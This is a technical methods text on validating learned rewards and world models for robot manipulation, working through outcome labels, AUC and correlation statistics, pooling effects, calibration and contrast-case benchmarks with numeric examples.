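Labelling outcomes from simulator state takes little effort and is repeatable, but the success rule must also be checked. Wan and colleagues warn that a run can satisfy a rule about the final state exactly and still fail the task. For example, a rule that requires the cup to be within two centimetres of the plate would accept a cup that the gripper is still holding just above it. A success rule may also ignore harm done during the run. Wan and colleagues report that, on benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are consistently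 not safer.

Real execution is the closest of the four to the actual target, but a single attempt can be a noisy label. If the same commands put the cup on the plate seven times out of ten, a single attempt has a 30% chance of being labelled a failure. Repeating a sample of executions measures this noise, and the correlation between first and second attempts can serve as ρ_label in the attenuation formula. According to Tian and colleagues, the main difficulties are matching the starting scene, keeping the hardware safe and resetting the objects after every attempt.

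Using a general vision-language model instead of a person to judge rollouts saves labour but introduces new errors. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which leading multimodal models made mistakes on tasks that people judged easily, including calling a failed attempt to open a drawer a success.

Of the sources of rollouts, world models most need checking against reality. Shang and colleagues trained five versions of the π0.5 policy on between 10% and 100% of a dataset to get policies of different strengths. They ran each version in the RoboTwin simulator and in two world models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, where a vision-language model decided whether the task had succeeded. Success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in the simulator, while the correlation for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was weaker. Both world models gave consistently higher success rates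 than the simulator.

Shang and colleagues suggest that the world models partly overfitted to successful recordings, which fits the shortage of failure data. The vision-language judge may also have labelled some failures as successes. Either way, a world model that ranks policies correctly can still produce too many false successes to be used to label individual rollouts.

### Outcome preservation

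Such labels need a property that Wan and colleagues call *outcome preservation*, meaning that a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure that the real execution would have reached. Judging it requires checking both whether the policy's actions would complete the task and whether the video faithfully shows what those actions do. If the gripper misses the cup but the world model generates the cup rising anyway, the video shows a success that the policy's actions would not have produced.

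The direct test is to run the same commands in the world model and on the robot, from the same starting scene, and compare the results attempt by attempt. Comparing only the averages can hide serious errors. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts and the world model also shows 20 successes, but only 12 attempts succeed in both. Both success rates are 40%, yet the world model gets 16 of the 50 outcomes wrong, showing eight real failures as successes and eight real successes as failures.

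For the same reason, correcting the average doesn't fix individual labels. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which runs a small number of paired real and simulated trials and shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. This can improve the estimate of how good a policy is, but checking a reward requires knowing which rollouts succeeded.

When there is no real execution for comparison, some researchers ask a person to judge the generated rollout. Wan and colleagues cite VeoEval as an example, in which people score policies running inside a video world model. This is better than accepting the prediction without review, since a person can reject a cup that rises without being gripped. But the label is the person's estimate of what would have happened, and it is least reliable when the video is misleading, as with a grasp that looks firm but would slip.

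When the robot's commands come from an IDM, the outcome depends on both the video and the IDM. The robot may fail on a sound video because the IDM inferred the wrong action from a frame, or succeed despite a defect in the video because the IDM's commands didn't reproduce it.

Decoding the videos with a second IDM, as Wang and colleagues do, can also test the labels before training. If a rollout succeeds with one IDM and fails with the other, its label depends on the choice of IDM, and the tester should report it separately.

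### Keeping the label independent of the score

A reward and an outcome label can agree even when both are wrong, if they depend on the same faulty component. *Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how close this dependence can be. The researchers trained a model that generates a video of the task and the robot's actions together. The actions often failed to produce what the video showed, so they used a frozen copy of Ctrl-World to predict the result of the actions.

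Qiao and colleagues' reward has two parts. The first compares the generated video with Ctrl-World's prediction, pixel by pixel, and scores closer matches higher. The second compares the last frame of Ctrl-World's prediction with an image of the completed task. To check whether the reward tracked success, they compared it with a success label, which a classifier assigned from that same last frame.

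On two tasks, closing a laptop and stacking cups, successful rollouts clearly scored higher than failed ones. On the other two, placing a coloured duck in a basket and pushing a T-shaped block into position, the scores of successes and failures overlapped substantially.

The reward and the label both depend on Ctrl-World's predictions. If Ctrl-World wrongly predicts that the laptop lid closes, the last frame looks like the goal image, so the reward rises and the classifier labels the rollout a success. The reward and label would then agree even though the real lid stayed open. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the "model space", meaning the world as Ctrl-World predicts it. The rollouts also came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate how the reward behaves on the initial policy.

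The real-robot trials provide independent evidence that the training helped. Average success on the four tasks rose from 43.4% before training to 75.1% after. Successes on the laptop task rose from 11 to 34 in 50 attempts. They also rose on the block task, where the reward had separated success from failure poorly, from 21 to 44 in 90. But the trials don't pair each rollout's reward with its real outcome, so they can't be used to measure how often the reward gave a high score to a real failure.

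The label also became harder to interpret during training. In a separate laptop experiment, the rewards kept rising, but the success rate given by the classifier peaked after about ten updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have moved to behaviour that Ctrl-World predicts poorly, in which case the fall wouldn't mean that the policy had become worse. Without labels from another source, it is hard to tell whether the policy became worse or Ctrl-World's predictions became less accurate.

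A tester can check for this problem before collecting anything by listing the components that the score and the label share. In Wang and colleagues' outcome comparison, the shared component was the IDM. It could also be a vision-language model. Liang and colleagues warn that agreement with a related model may reflect an inherited bias. A shared camera matters too, because an obstruction can cause errors in both the reward and the human label. A tester can't remove every overlap, but can collect a small set of labels that avoids the shared component, such as from 50 real executions, to see how much of the agreement depends on it.

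### Whether better-looking video leads to more success

The available evidence is against substituting visual labels for outcomes, even though collecting them takes far fewer resources than running executions. This evidence is more limited than the headline correlations suggest.

Shang and colleagues' overall video score correlated weakly with planning success (0.360) but more strongly with the models' usefulness for producing training data (0.600). To measure that usefulness, they trained a separate π0.5 policy on 25 synthetic trajectories from each of six world models and ran it 100 times on each of two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. The policy trained on data from WoW succeeded 45% of the time on the bottle task and 71% on the bell task, compared with 7% and 68% for data from RoboMaster and 77% and 66% for real data.

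The correlation of 0.360 comes from only six models, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.91. The data are therefore compatible with a strong relation or with none, and they don't show that planning is less related to visual quality than data production is. The six models also exclude Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two commercial generators that human raters liked best, and leaving out the top of the range can weaken a correlation.

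The IDM in the planning test reads the world model's internal features instead of the finished video, so the outcome can depend on information that viewers can't see. The outcome therefore doesn't directly test whether the visible video was executable.

The separate measures are more informative than the overall score, which averages image sharpness with quantities such as instruction following. Wan 2.6 had the highest image quality of the 14 models, 0.68, but scored 0.12 for the accuracy of the arm's path. Ctrl-World had the best path accuracy, 0.48, with an image quality of 0.35. Among the six models tested as planners, the correlation between image quality and average success is about 0.18, calculated from the published figures.

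*World-in-World* examines the question with a different design. An agent proposes several plans, a world model generates a video of each plan's predicted outcome, and the agent carries out the plan with the best one. It then observes the new situation and repeats the process. Because the agent supplies the actions, this design doesn't need an IDM to extract them from the video.

The clearest results come from a task of 551 episodes in which the agent moves through a building to identify a partly hidden object. The agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model, 58.3% with the video generator Wan 2.1, and 62.6% after Wan 2.1 was trained further on pairs of actions and observations. The benchmark's finding that controllability matters more than visual quality comes from this task. The researchers measured controllability by comparing the predicted view with the view the action produced.

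The differences were much smaller in robot manipulation. Over four tasks with 50 episodes each, the agent succeeded 44.5% of the time without a world model and 46.5% with the best one. That difference of about four episodes in 200 is too small to show which property of the video mattered. The strongest evidence for controllability therefore comes from tasks involving viewpoints in a building, which don't require gripping anything.

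Qiao and colleagues tested one model at four stages of training, all before reinforcement learning, and sampled 100 pairs of predicted videos and actions from 20 starting situations at each stage. The share of the model's own videos that showed a completed task rose from 18% to 50%. When Ctrl-World predicted the result of the accompanying actions, the share stayed between 6% and 13%. Both results depend on the same classifier and neither comes from a real robot, but they show that a model can learn to depict success well before its actions are predicted to achieve it.

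All these studies compare different models or different stages of training. A reward used for training has to rank videos that one generator makes from the same starting image, and the relation between visual quality and success may be stronger or weaker among those videos. A reference set labelled for both measures that relation directly. Suppose that 80 of 100 videos are clean and 40 of those succeed, while 5 of the 20 with artifacts succeed. Clean videos are then twice as likely to succeed, but 40 of the 55 failures are also clean, and a reward that only detects artifacts would miss those 40.

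## Comparing scores between groups and measuring agreement

Once every rollout has its labels, the tester runs the reward on the whole set and compares scores between clean videos and videos with artifacts, and between successes and failures. The tester can also compare successes with failures among the clean videos only. In the earlier example of 100 videos, 80 are clean (40 succeed) and 20 have artifacts (5 succeed). A reward that gives every clean video 1 and every other video 0 perfectly separates clean videos from those with artifacts. It also gives successes a higher average than failures, 0.89 against 0.73, and so appears to track task success. But clean successes and clean failures all score 1, so the difference in averages arises only because failures have artifacts more often.

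### Ten scores and several statistics

Suppose five successful cup rollouts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five failed ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The group means are 0.68 and 0.36, a difference of 0.32. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the difference to 3.2 without changing how the rollouts rank, so we can't use the difference in means to compare two rewards with different scales.

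The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. To calculate it by hand, compare each success with all five failures:

| Success | Failures it outscores | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

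The points for the 25 pairs add up to 21.5, so the AUC is 21.5/25, or 0.86. A reward that orders every pair correctly has an AUC of 1, and one that gives every rollout the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of successes scoring above a threshold against the share of failures scoring above it as the threshold moves. In *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists why this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. In their case, the successes were diseased patients, and the scores were how strongly a person reading the images suspected disease.

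The next table applies the common statistics to the same ten rollouts. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

| Statistic | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | mean of successes − mean of failures | 0.32 | How far apart are the groups, in the reward's units? |
| Standardised difference | difference of means / standard deviation within groups | 1.47 | How far apart are they compared with the spread inside each group? |
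| AUC | (wins + ½ ties) / (n_S × n_F) | 0.86 | How often does a success outscore a failure? |
| Pearson's r | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²] | 0.63 | How closely do score x and label y follow a straight line? |
| Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r calculated on ranks | 0.63 | Do score and label rise together, in whatever shape? |
| Kendall's τ_b | (C − D) / √[(N − T_x)(N − T_y)] | 0.54 | By how much do correctly ordered pairs outnumber wrongly ordered ones? |

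In Kendall's formula, C is the number of pairs that the score orders correctly (here 21), D is the number it orders wrongly (3), T_x is the number tied on score (1), T_y is the number tied on label (20), and N is the total number of pairs (45).

These values run from 0.54 to 0.86 for the same data, so a reward with a correlation of 0.6 in one paper may be better than one with an AUC of 0.8 in another. The correlations also have a lower maximum when the label has only two values. If all five successes outscored all five failures, Spearman's ρ would be only 0.87 and Kendall's τ_b only 0.75. The correlations suit graded labels better, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

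Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with different labels that the score puts in the right order. It extends the AUC to graded labels, and equals the AUC when there are two outcomes and ties count as half. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the 72% to 77% that Tian and colleagues measured on picking and placing corresponds to a τ of about 0.44 to 0.54.

The AUC gives every pair of a success and a failure the same weight, but best-of-n selection depends only on which rollout scores highest. Suppose a test set has 50 successes and 50 failures, and five of the failures outscore everything else while the other 45 score below every success. The AUC is 0.90, yet the highest scorer among eight random rollouts is a failure about a third of the time. If the reward will be used to select rollouts, the tester should also report how often the top scorer in a group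 of the intended size succeeds.

### How many rollouts the comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil also derived an approximate standard error for an AUC of A:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n_S − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_F − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_S × n_F)}

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random successes both outscore one random failure, and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one random success outscores two random failures. For an observed AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With ten successes and ten failures, the sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.64 = 1.04. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.10.

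| Successes | Failures | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.102 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.058 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.026 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Ninety extra failures barely help when there are only ten successes. This is why it pays to add rollouts to the smaller group.

The same formula gives the range of AUCs to expect from a reward whose scores are unrelated to success. With ten rollouts in each group, the standard error around 0.5 is 0.13, so the AUC will fall between 0.24 and 0.76 in about 95% of samples. An AUC of 0.75 would therefore be weak evidence with groups of this size, which Wang and colleagues used for each task. With 50 rollouts in each group, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.61.

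*Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* compares two methods, including the placement method, which uses the actual scores instead of approximating Q₁ and Q₂. Each success gets a placement value, the share of failures it outscores, and each failure gets the share of successes that outscore it. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the successes' values divided by n_S plus the variance of the failures' values divided by n_F. For the ten cup rollouts, this gives a standard error of 0.12, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.13. With either standard error, adding two standard errors to the AUC of 0.86 gives a number above 1, a sign that ten rollouts are too few for this kind of interval.

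A comparison of two rewards on the same rollouts needs one more term, because a rollout that is hard for one reward is often hard for the other. As *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains, taking account of the correlation r between the two AUCs can reduce the uncertainty about their difference:

SE(A₁ − A₂) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

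Treating the rewards as if each had its own sample would leave out the last term and could hide a real difference.

Success rates and correlations need intervals too. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n). It stays between 0 and 1 even when p is at or near either limit. *WorldArena 2.0* uses it for robot trials with ten attempts per condition. If all ten attempts fail, the interval runs from 0 to 27.8%. For Pearson's r, a common approximation converts r to ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back. This method gave the very wide interval around Shang and colleagues' correlation of 0.360 from six models.

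### Rollouts that share a task or a starting image

All these formulas assume independent rollouts, which rollouts from one starting image are not. The design effect gives a rough idea of the cost:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Here m is the number of rollouts per image, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between images. With eight rollouts from each of five images and an ICC of 0.3, the 40 rollouts carry about as much information about an average as 13 independent ones.

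The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can respect this grouping if it resamples whole tasks:

1. Calculate the AUC within each task.
2. Draw as many tasks as there are in the set, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the AUCs of the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

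Resampling tasks helps the tester judge whether the result would hold on other tasks of the same kind. If training will use exactly the tasks in the set, the tester can keep them fixed and resample starting images within each task. In both cases, the tester keeps all rollouts from a chosen image together.

The bootstrap doesn't help much with very few tasks. Three tasks can form only ten different samples, so the interval would mean little, and it is better to report the three AUCs separately. A hundred more rollouts of the same three tasks would make each AUC more precise but would add no evidence about other tasks.

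### Pooled agreement and agreement within a task

A pooled AUC can be high even when the reward can't distinguish a success from a failure on any task. Suppose every rollout of an easy task scores 0.8 and 90 of 100 succeed, while every rollout of a hard task scores 0.3 and 10 of 100 succeed. Pooling gives 100 successes and 100 failures, which form 10,000 pairs:

- In 8,100 pairs, an easy success (0.8) outscores a hard failure (0.3).
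- In 1,800 pairs, both rollouts come from the same task and tie, which earns 900 points.
- In 100 pairs, a hard success (0.3) loses to an easy failure (0.8).

The pooled AUC is 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

The policy would learn nothing from this reward in group-relative training, because all eight scores in a group would be equal, making every advantage zero. The reward would still be useful for predicting which of two tasks the policy is more likely to complete.

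Pooling tasks can also make a good reward look mediocre. Suppose successes score 0.4 and failures 0.3 on one task, and successes score 0.9 and failures 0.8 on another, with equal numbers of each. The AUC is 1 within each task but only 0.75 when pooled, because the first task's successes score lower than the second task's failures. This offset between tasks would not harm group-relative training.

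The most relevant figure for such training comes from comparing rollouts only with others from the same starting image. The tester adds up the points over all same-image pairs of a success and a failure, then divides by the number of those pairs. Images whose rollouts all succeed or all fail contribute no pairs, and they can be the majority. If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, only about a third of groups of eight contain a success. Training still assigns advantages in the other groups, but success labels can't show whether the reward ranks their rollouts sensibly. Finer labels, such as the number of steps completed, can test the reward there.

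### Successes and failures from different sources

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned reward on more real-robot rollouts than most papers use. The reward model learns only from successful demonstrations. It uses recent frames and the instruction to predict how the scene should change over the next half second if the attempt is going well. The predicted and actual changes are both vectors in an image encoder's output space. The reward multiplies the cosine similarity of the two vectors by a factor that falls when the actual change is too large or too small, then subtracts 0.3 times the shortfall in that factor.

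If a change is in exactly the right direction but half the predicted size, the factor is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If nothing moves when the model predicts movement, the score is about −0.3. A motionless arm therefore scores badly here, although it gets the best possible score under Wang and colleagues' formula.

The test set has 50 human demonstrations and 50 rollouts from a fine-tuned policy for each of four tabletop tasks. Of these 400 trajectories, 234 are successes and 166 are failures. Zhang and colleagues averaged each reward over each trajectory. Before measuring the gap between successes and failures, they rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 1. ROBOMETER and Robo-Dopamine are earlier reward models that estimate progress.

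| Measure | Dream2Reward | ROBOMETER | Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Average score of successes minus that of failures | +0.376 | +0.253 | −0.107 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the top two AUCs as similar. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.013, so the difference of 0.02 could be due to chance even if the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5. The gap favours Dream2Reward more clearly, but it depends on the rescaling, because a few extreme scores can compress the rest.

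A more serious difficulty is that most of the successes are human demonstrations. All 200 human demonstrations succeeded, but only 34 of the 200 policy rollouts did. A scorer that ignored the task and gave 1 to every human demonstration and 0 to every policy rollout would rank the success above the failure in 200 × 166 pairs and tie in the other 34 × 166. Counting each tie as half, its AUC would be (200 + 17) / 234 = 0.93, the same as ROBOMETER's.

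This doesn't prove that either reward recognises the human operator, but it does mean that an AUC of 0.95 says little about policy rollouts. The overall figure is a weighted average:

0.95 = (200/234) × A_demo + (34/234) × A_policy

A_demo compares the human demonstrations with the failures, and A_policy compares the policy's successes with its failures. A_policy would be only about 0.66 if every demonstration outscored every failure, and could be 1 at the other extreme. A_policy is the figure that matters because a reward used for training will score policy rollouts. It is based on 34 successes, eight or nine per task.

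A separate test by Zhang and colleagues avoids the mixture of sources. It uses RoboArena recordings of policies on 40 tasks, with human quality ratings. Within each task, they took the steps with below-median reward and measured how well the reward separated steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. On its weakest task, Dream2Reward had an AUC of 0.661, against 0.580 for ROBOMETER and 0.333 for Robo-Dopamine. Reporting the weakest task is good practice because an average can hide a task on which the reward tends to score failure above success. These AUCs compare single steps, so they don't show how well the reward ranks whole rollouts.

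The same paper contains a real case in which pooling hides a pattern. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the comparison of changes with denoising energy, a measure of how well the underlying generative model accounts for what happened. The AUC over all tasks together was 0.458, close to chance, but the average within tasks was 0.273. So in a typical task the score ranked failures above successes in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, which is a fairly strong relation in the wrong direction. Here too, the difference between human and policy motion may explain part of this relation.

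### Partial success and human preferences

Long tasks often end in partial success, which a success-or-failure label can't represent. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their reward on 36 real rollouts for each of two tasks, folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. In each task, twelve rollouts succeeded, twelve partly succeeded and twelve failed. The rollouts came from one policy at several stages of its training. SARM2 first classifies the basic action under way, such as grabbing or folding, and then estimates how much of the task remains.

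Chen and colleagues turned each reward's progress curve into one of the three labels. A rollout counts as a success if its final progress exceeds 0.8 and its average over the last third exceeds 0.6. The rule then splits the remaining rollouts at the median of their average progress and labels the upper half partial and the lower half failed. The summary score is

ρ = (correct − incorrect) / 36

Despite the symbol, this is not a correlation. Guessing among three labels gets about 12 of 36 right and so scores −1/3, not zero. The number correct is 18 × (1 + ρ), which makes the results easier to read:

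| Reward | Shorts: ρ | Correct of 36 | Whiteboard: ρ | Correct of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM2 | 0.833 | 33 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on the ten tasks of the study | 0.667 | 30 | 0.000 | 18 |
| ReWiND | 0.167 | 21 | 0.222 | 22 |
| Robometer | 0.222 | 22 | −0.111 | 16 |
| TOPReward | −0.222 | 14 | −0.444 | 10 |

On the whiteboard, the 95% Wilson intervals for accuracy are 68% to 92% for SARM2 and 34% to 66% for the fine-tuned Robometer, so SARM2's advantage is probably real. On the shorts, the two differ by three rollouts out of 36, which could easily be chance.

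The median split helps every reward in the table because half of the unsuccessful rollouts are partial successes and half are failures, and the split reproduces those proportions automatically. Labelling even one rollout this way requires the whole test set, so a user judging a single new rollout would need a fixed threshold chosen on other data and should expect lower accuracy.

The classification results also depend on both the level of the scores and their order. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of TOPReward and the original Robometer mainly to overoptimistic estimates. A reward that adds 0.3 to the progress of every rollout would label many failures as successes, but it could still put all 36 rollouts in the right order, which is what group-relative training needs. Pairwise accuracy would measure the order separately. Each task has 432 pairs of rollouts with different labels,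 144 for each pairing of success, partial success and failure.

Chen and colleagues also measured each reward's error on held-out human demonstrations, but this error poorly predicted the results on rollouts. On the five standard tasks, which include folding shorts, ReWiND and a version of SARM2 without the step that classifies actions had nearly the same mean squared error (0.026 and 0.025). Yet ReWiND labelled 21 of the 36 shorts rollouts correctly, while the SARM2 version labelled 28 correctly.

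For visual quality, the reference is often a human preference between two videos. *WorldReward* (2026) describes a reward for world models that respond to camera commands such as "forward" or "left". The reward model cuts each pair of videos into chunks that match the commands, judges every chunk and combines the judgments by vote. It takes separate votes on whether the camera followed the commands and on visual quality. The benchmark has 760 pairs, with separate human labels for consistency with the commands, appearance and motion.

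*WorldReward* reports that the reward agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-5.5 did on all three properties, by 3.42, 1.45 and 3.56 percentage points. On 760 pairs, those margins are 26, 11 and 27 pairs. Whether they exceed chance depends on how often exactly one of the two judges was right. If that happened on 150 pairs, chance alone would produce a net difference with a standard deviation of about √150, or 12 pairs. The margins for commands and motion would then be about two standard deviations, and the margin for appearance less than one.

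Hugging Face's *WorldReward 9B* model card calls the agreement "three-way", which normally means that the labels are left, right and tie. Chance agreement then depends on how often people chose each label, rather than being fixed at one half. A reward that outputs a continuous score almost never produces an exact tie, so the tester has to choose a margin below which two scores count as equal. The tester should choose this margin using separate data, and should also report accuracy on the pairs for which people had a preference.

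### Scores meant as probabilities

Some rewards output a probability of success. Such a reward is calibrated if its scores match the observed success rates, so that about 80% of rollouts scoring about 0.8 succeed. To check this, the tester sorts the rollouts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that succeeded. If 50 rollouts average 0.8 and only 30 of them succeed, the reward overestimates the probability of success by 0.2 in that bin. The expected calibration error is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of rollouts in each bin.

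The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A constant score of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. On a set where 10% of rollouts succeed, a constant score of 0.1 gives 0.09, so a low Brier score does not prove that the reward can distinguish successes from failures.

Calibration is separate from ordering, so halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged. Bad calibration does the most harm when the score is compared with a fixed threshold, for example when a robot stops as soon as the estimated chance of success passes 0.9.

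The tester should measure calibration on rollouts in their natural proportions, because a set with equal successes and failures can make a perfectly calibrated reward look badly underconfident. Suppose a policy succeeds 10% of the time and a score of 0.25, or odds of one to three, is correct for some group of its rollouts. Balancing the set makes successes nine times as common relative to failures, so the odds become three to one and 75% of the group's rollouts in the balanced set are successes.

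### Correlation across trained models

Many papers report the correlation between each model's average score and its success rate. This correlation can be high even when the reward is nearly useless on single rollouts. For example, if scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 for successes and 0.45 for failures, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, the AUC is only 0.59. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would then average 0.47, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would average 0.53. With 1,000 rollouts from each, the reward will almost always rank the two policies correctly, because averaging removes most of the noise. Training on groups of eight rollouts leaves too few scores to average out the noise this way.

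*WorldArena 2.0* gives several reasons to be cautious about correlations of this kind. The researchers trained robot policies inside seven world models, on two tasks and with three learned rewards: a small network trained on simulator data, a general vision-language model, and the similarity of a frame to an image of the goal. They then measured every policy's success in the simulator and tested whether the world models that produced good policies under one reward also did so under another.

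For the small network and the vision-language model, Spearman's ρ was 0.846 over 18 points. Four of those points were baselines that used no learned reward: a policy before reinforcement learning and a policy trained in the simulator, on each of the two tasks. Each baseline has the same success rate on both axes by construction. Without the baselines, ρ fell to 0.706 with the two tasks still pooled. For each task separately, again without the baselines, ρ calculated from the published success rates is 0.96 for clicking a bell and 0.68 for adjusting a bottle.

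These values show that the choice of world model mattered in a similar way under different rewards. This could happen even if the rewards shared a bias, so the values don't measure whether a reward tracks success. The researchers also call the correlations descriptive and say they don't measure the rewards' calibration.

Correlations between platforms are even less certain. Across six models, success in the RoboTwin simulator correlated with success on the real robot at ρ = 0.348 (p = 0.50). With six models, ρ must reach about 0.89 for p to fall below 0.05.

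A variable that affects both axes can also produce a correlation. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) examined validation loss, the average difference between a policy's actions and those in held-out demonstrations, which many laboratories use in place of robot trials. Like a learned reward, it is used to predict success without running the robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm dropping a ball into a basket, then compared validation loss with real-robot success across 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts.

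Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success. But both improve when a policy has more demonstrations to learn from, so Cowling simulated the correlation that would appear if only the number of demonstrations mattered. Cowling also calculated the correlation among checkpoints trained on equal amounts of data. Diffusion Policy appears twice because one version learned from demonstrations without the idle period at the start.

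| Policy | Observed ρ | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | ρ with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle period removed | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

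Every observed value is close to what the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and none of the correlations with equal data is distinguishable from zero. The last column is weak evidence, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts and differences between them are partly luck. Still, ACT's −0.88 gives no information beyond how much data each checkpoint had, although it would have looked like strong support for the error measure.

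Across the five lines of policies, each trained on 200 demonstrations, the relation was reversed, and policies with lower error tended to do worse (the correlation between error and success was +0.90). Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. With five points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction occurs by chance about 8% of the time. The policies also predict different numbers of steps ahead (24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT), and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. These results are a good reason not to use this measure to choose between kinds of policy, but they are not evidence that low error causes failure.

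Only SmolVLA and π0.5 predict equally far ahead. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost the same, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. The difference came almost entirely from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person demonstrating always moved the arm. Once Cowling excluded the motionless rollouts, SmolVLA's error did predict success across its checkpoints (ρ = −0.81).

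Cowling's method of subtracting the average for each data size before calculating the correlation applies directly to rewards. When the points are rollouts, the average to subtract is usually that of each task or starting image. When they are checkpoints from one training run, it is the average for each number of training steps, since the average reward and the success rate may both rise during training for unrelated reasons. Comparing several runs with different random seeds at the same step gives a fairer test.

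## Testing cases where misleading cues and the target come apart

A reward can separate successes from failures within every task and still track the wrong cue, because several cues usually change together. When the robot puts the cup on the plate, the arm also moves a lot, the cup travels, and the last frame looks like those of other successes. In a failed attempt, the arm often stalls before any of this happens. The table compares three hypothetical scorers, each of which measures one property.

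| Rollout | Amount of arm motion | Distance the cup travels | Cup on the plate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | High | High | Yes |
| Ordinary failure: the arm stalls above the cup | Low | Low | No |
| The arm makes the whole movement with an empty gripper | High | Low | No |
| The arm carries the cup to a saucer instead | High | High | No |

All three scorers rank the first rollout above the second. A thousand more rollouts of these two kinds would narrow the interval around the AUC, but they wouldn't show which property the score follows. The contrast cases in the last two rows do separate the scorers.

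### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues built the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K around such cases. It contains 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. The attempts come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots, so nobody staged the failures. Each video has the two kinds of label described earlier, one for the task state and one for whether the camera shows enough to judge it. The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and a model called Jev 1.14 that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers.

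Contrast cases are rare even among failures. Liang and colleagues scored one-second steps, and the task state got worse in 1,702 of them. In 92% of these, a failed attempt was ending or the robot had just dropped or mishandled the object. Only 54 came after the robot put an object in the wrong destination, and 15 came after an action that had no effect. Another 66, all from seven attempts, came after the robot lost progress it had already made. The benchmark therefore gathers such cases into four suites. Each suite specifies only which of two rollouts should score higher, or when an evaluator should withhold judgment, so the same test works for all five families of reward output.

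The Action–Effect suite covers cases where a robot makes a motion without producing its intended effect. In one video, the robot mimes watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video. Six evaluators' scores, including Claude Opus 5.5's, stayed level or rose after the failed watering.

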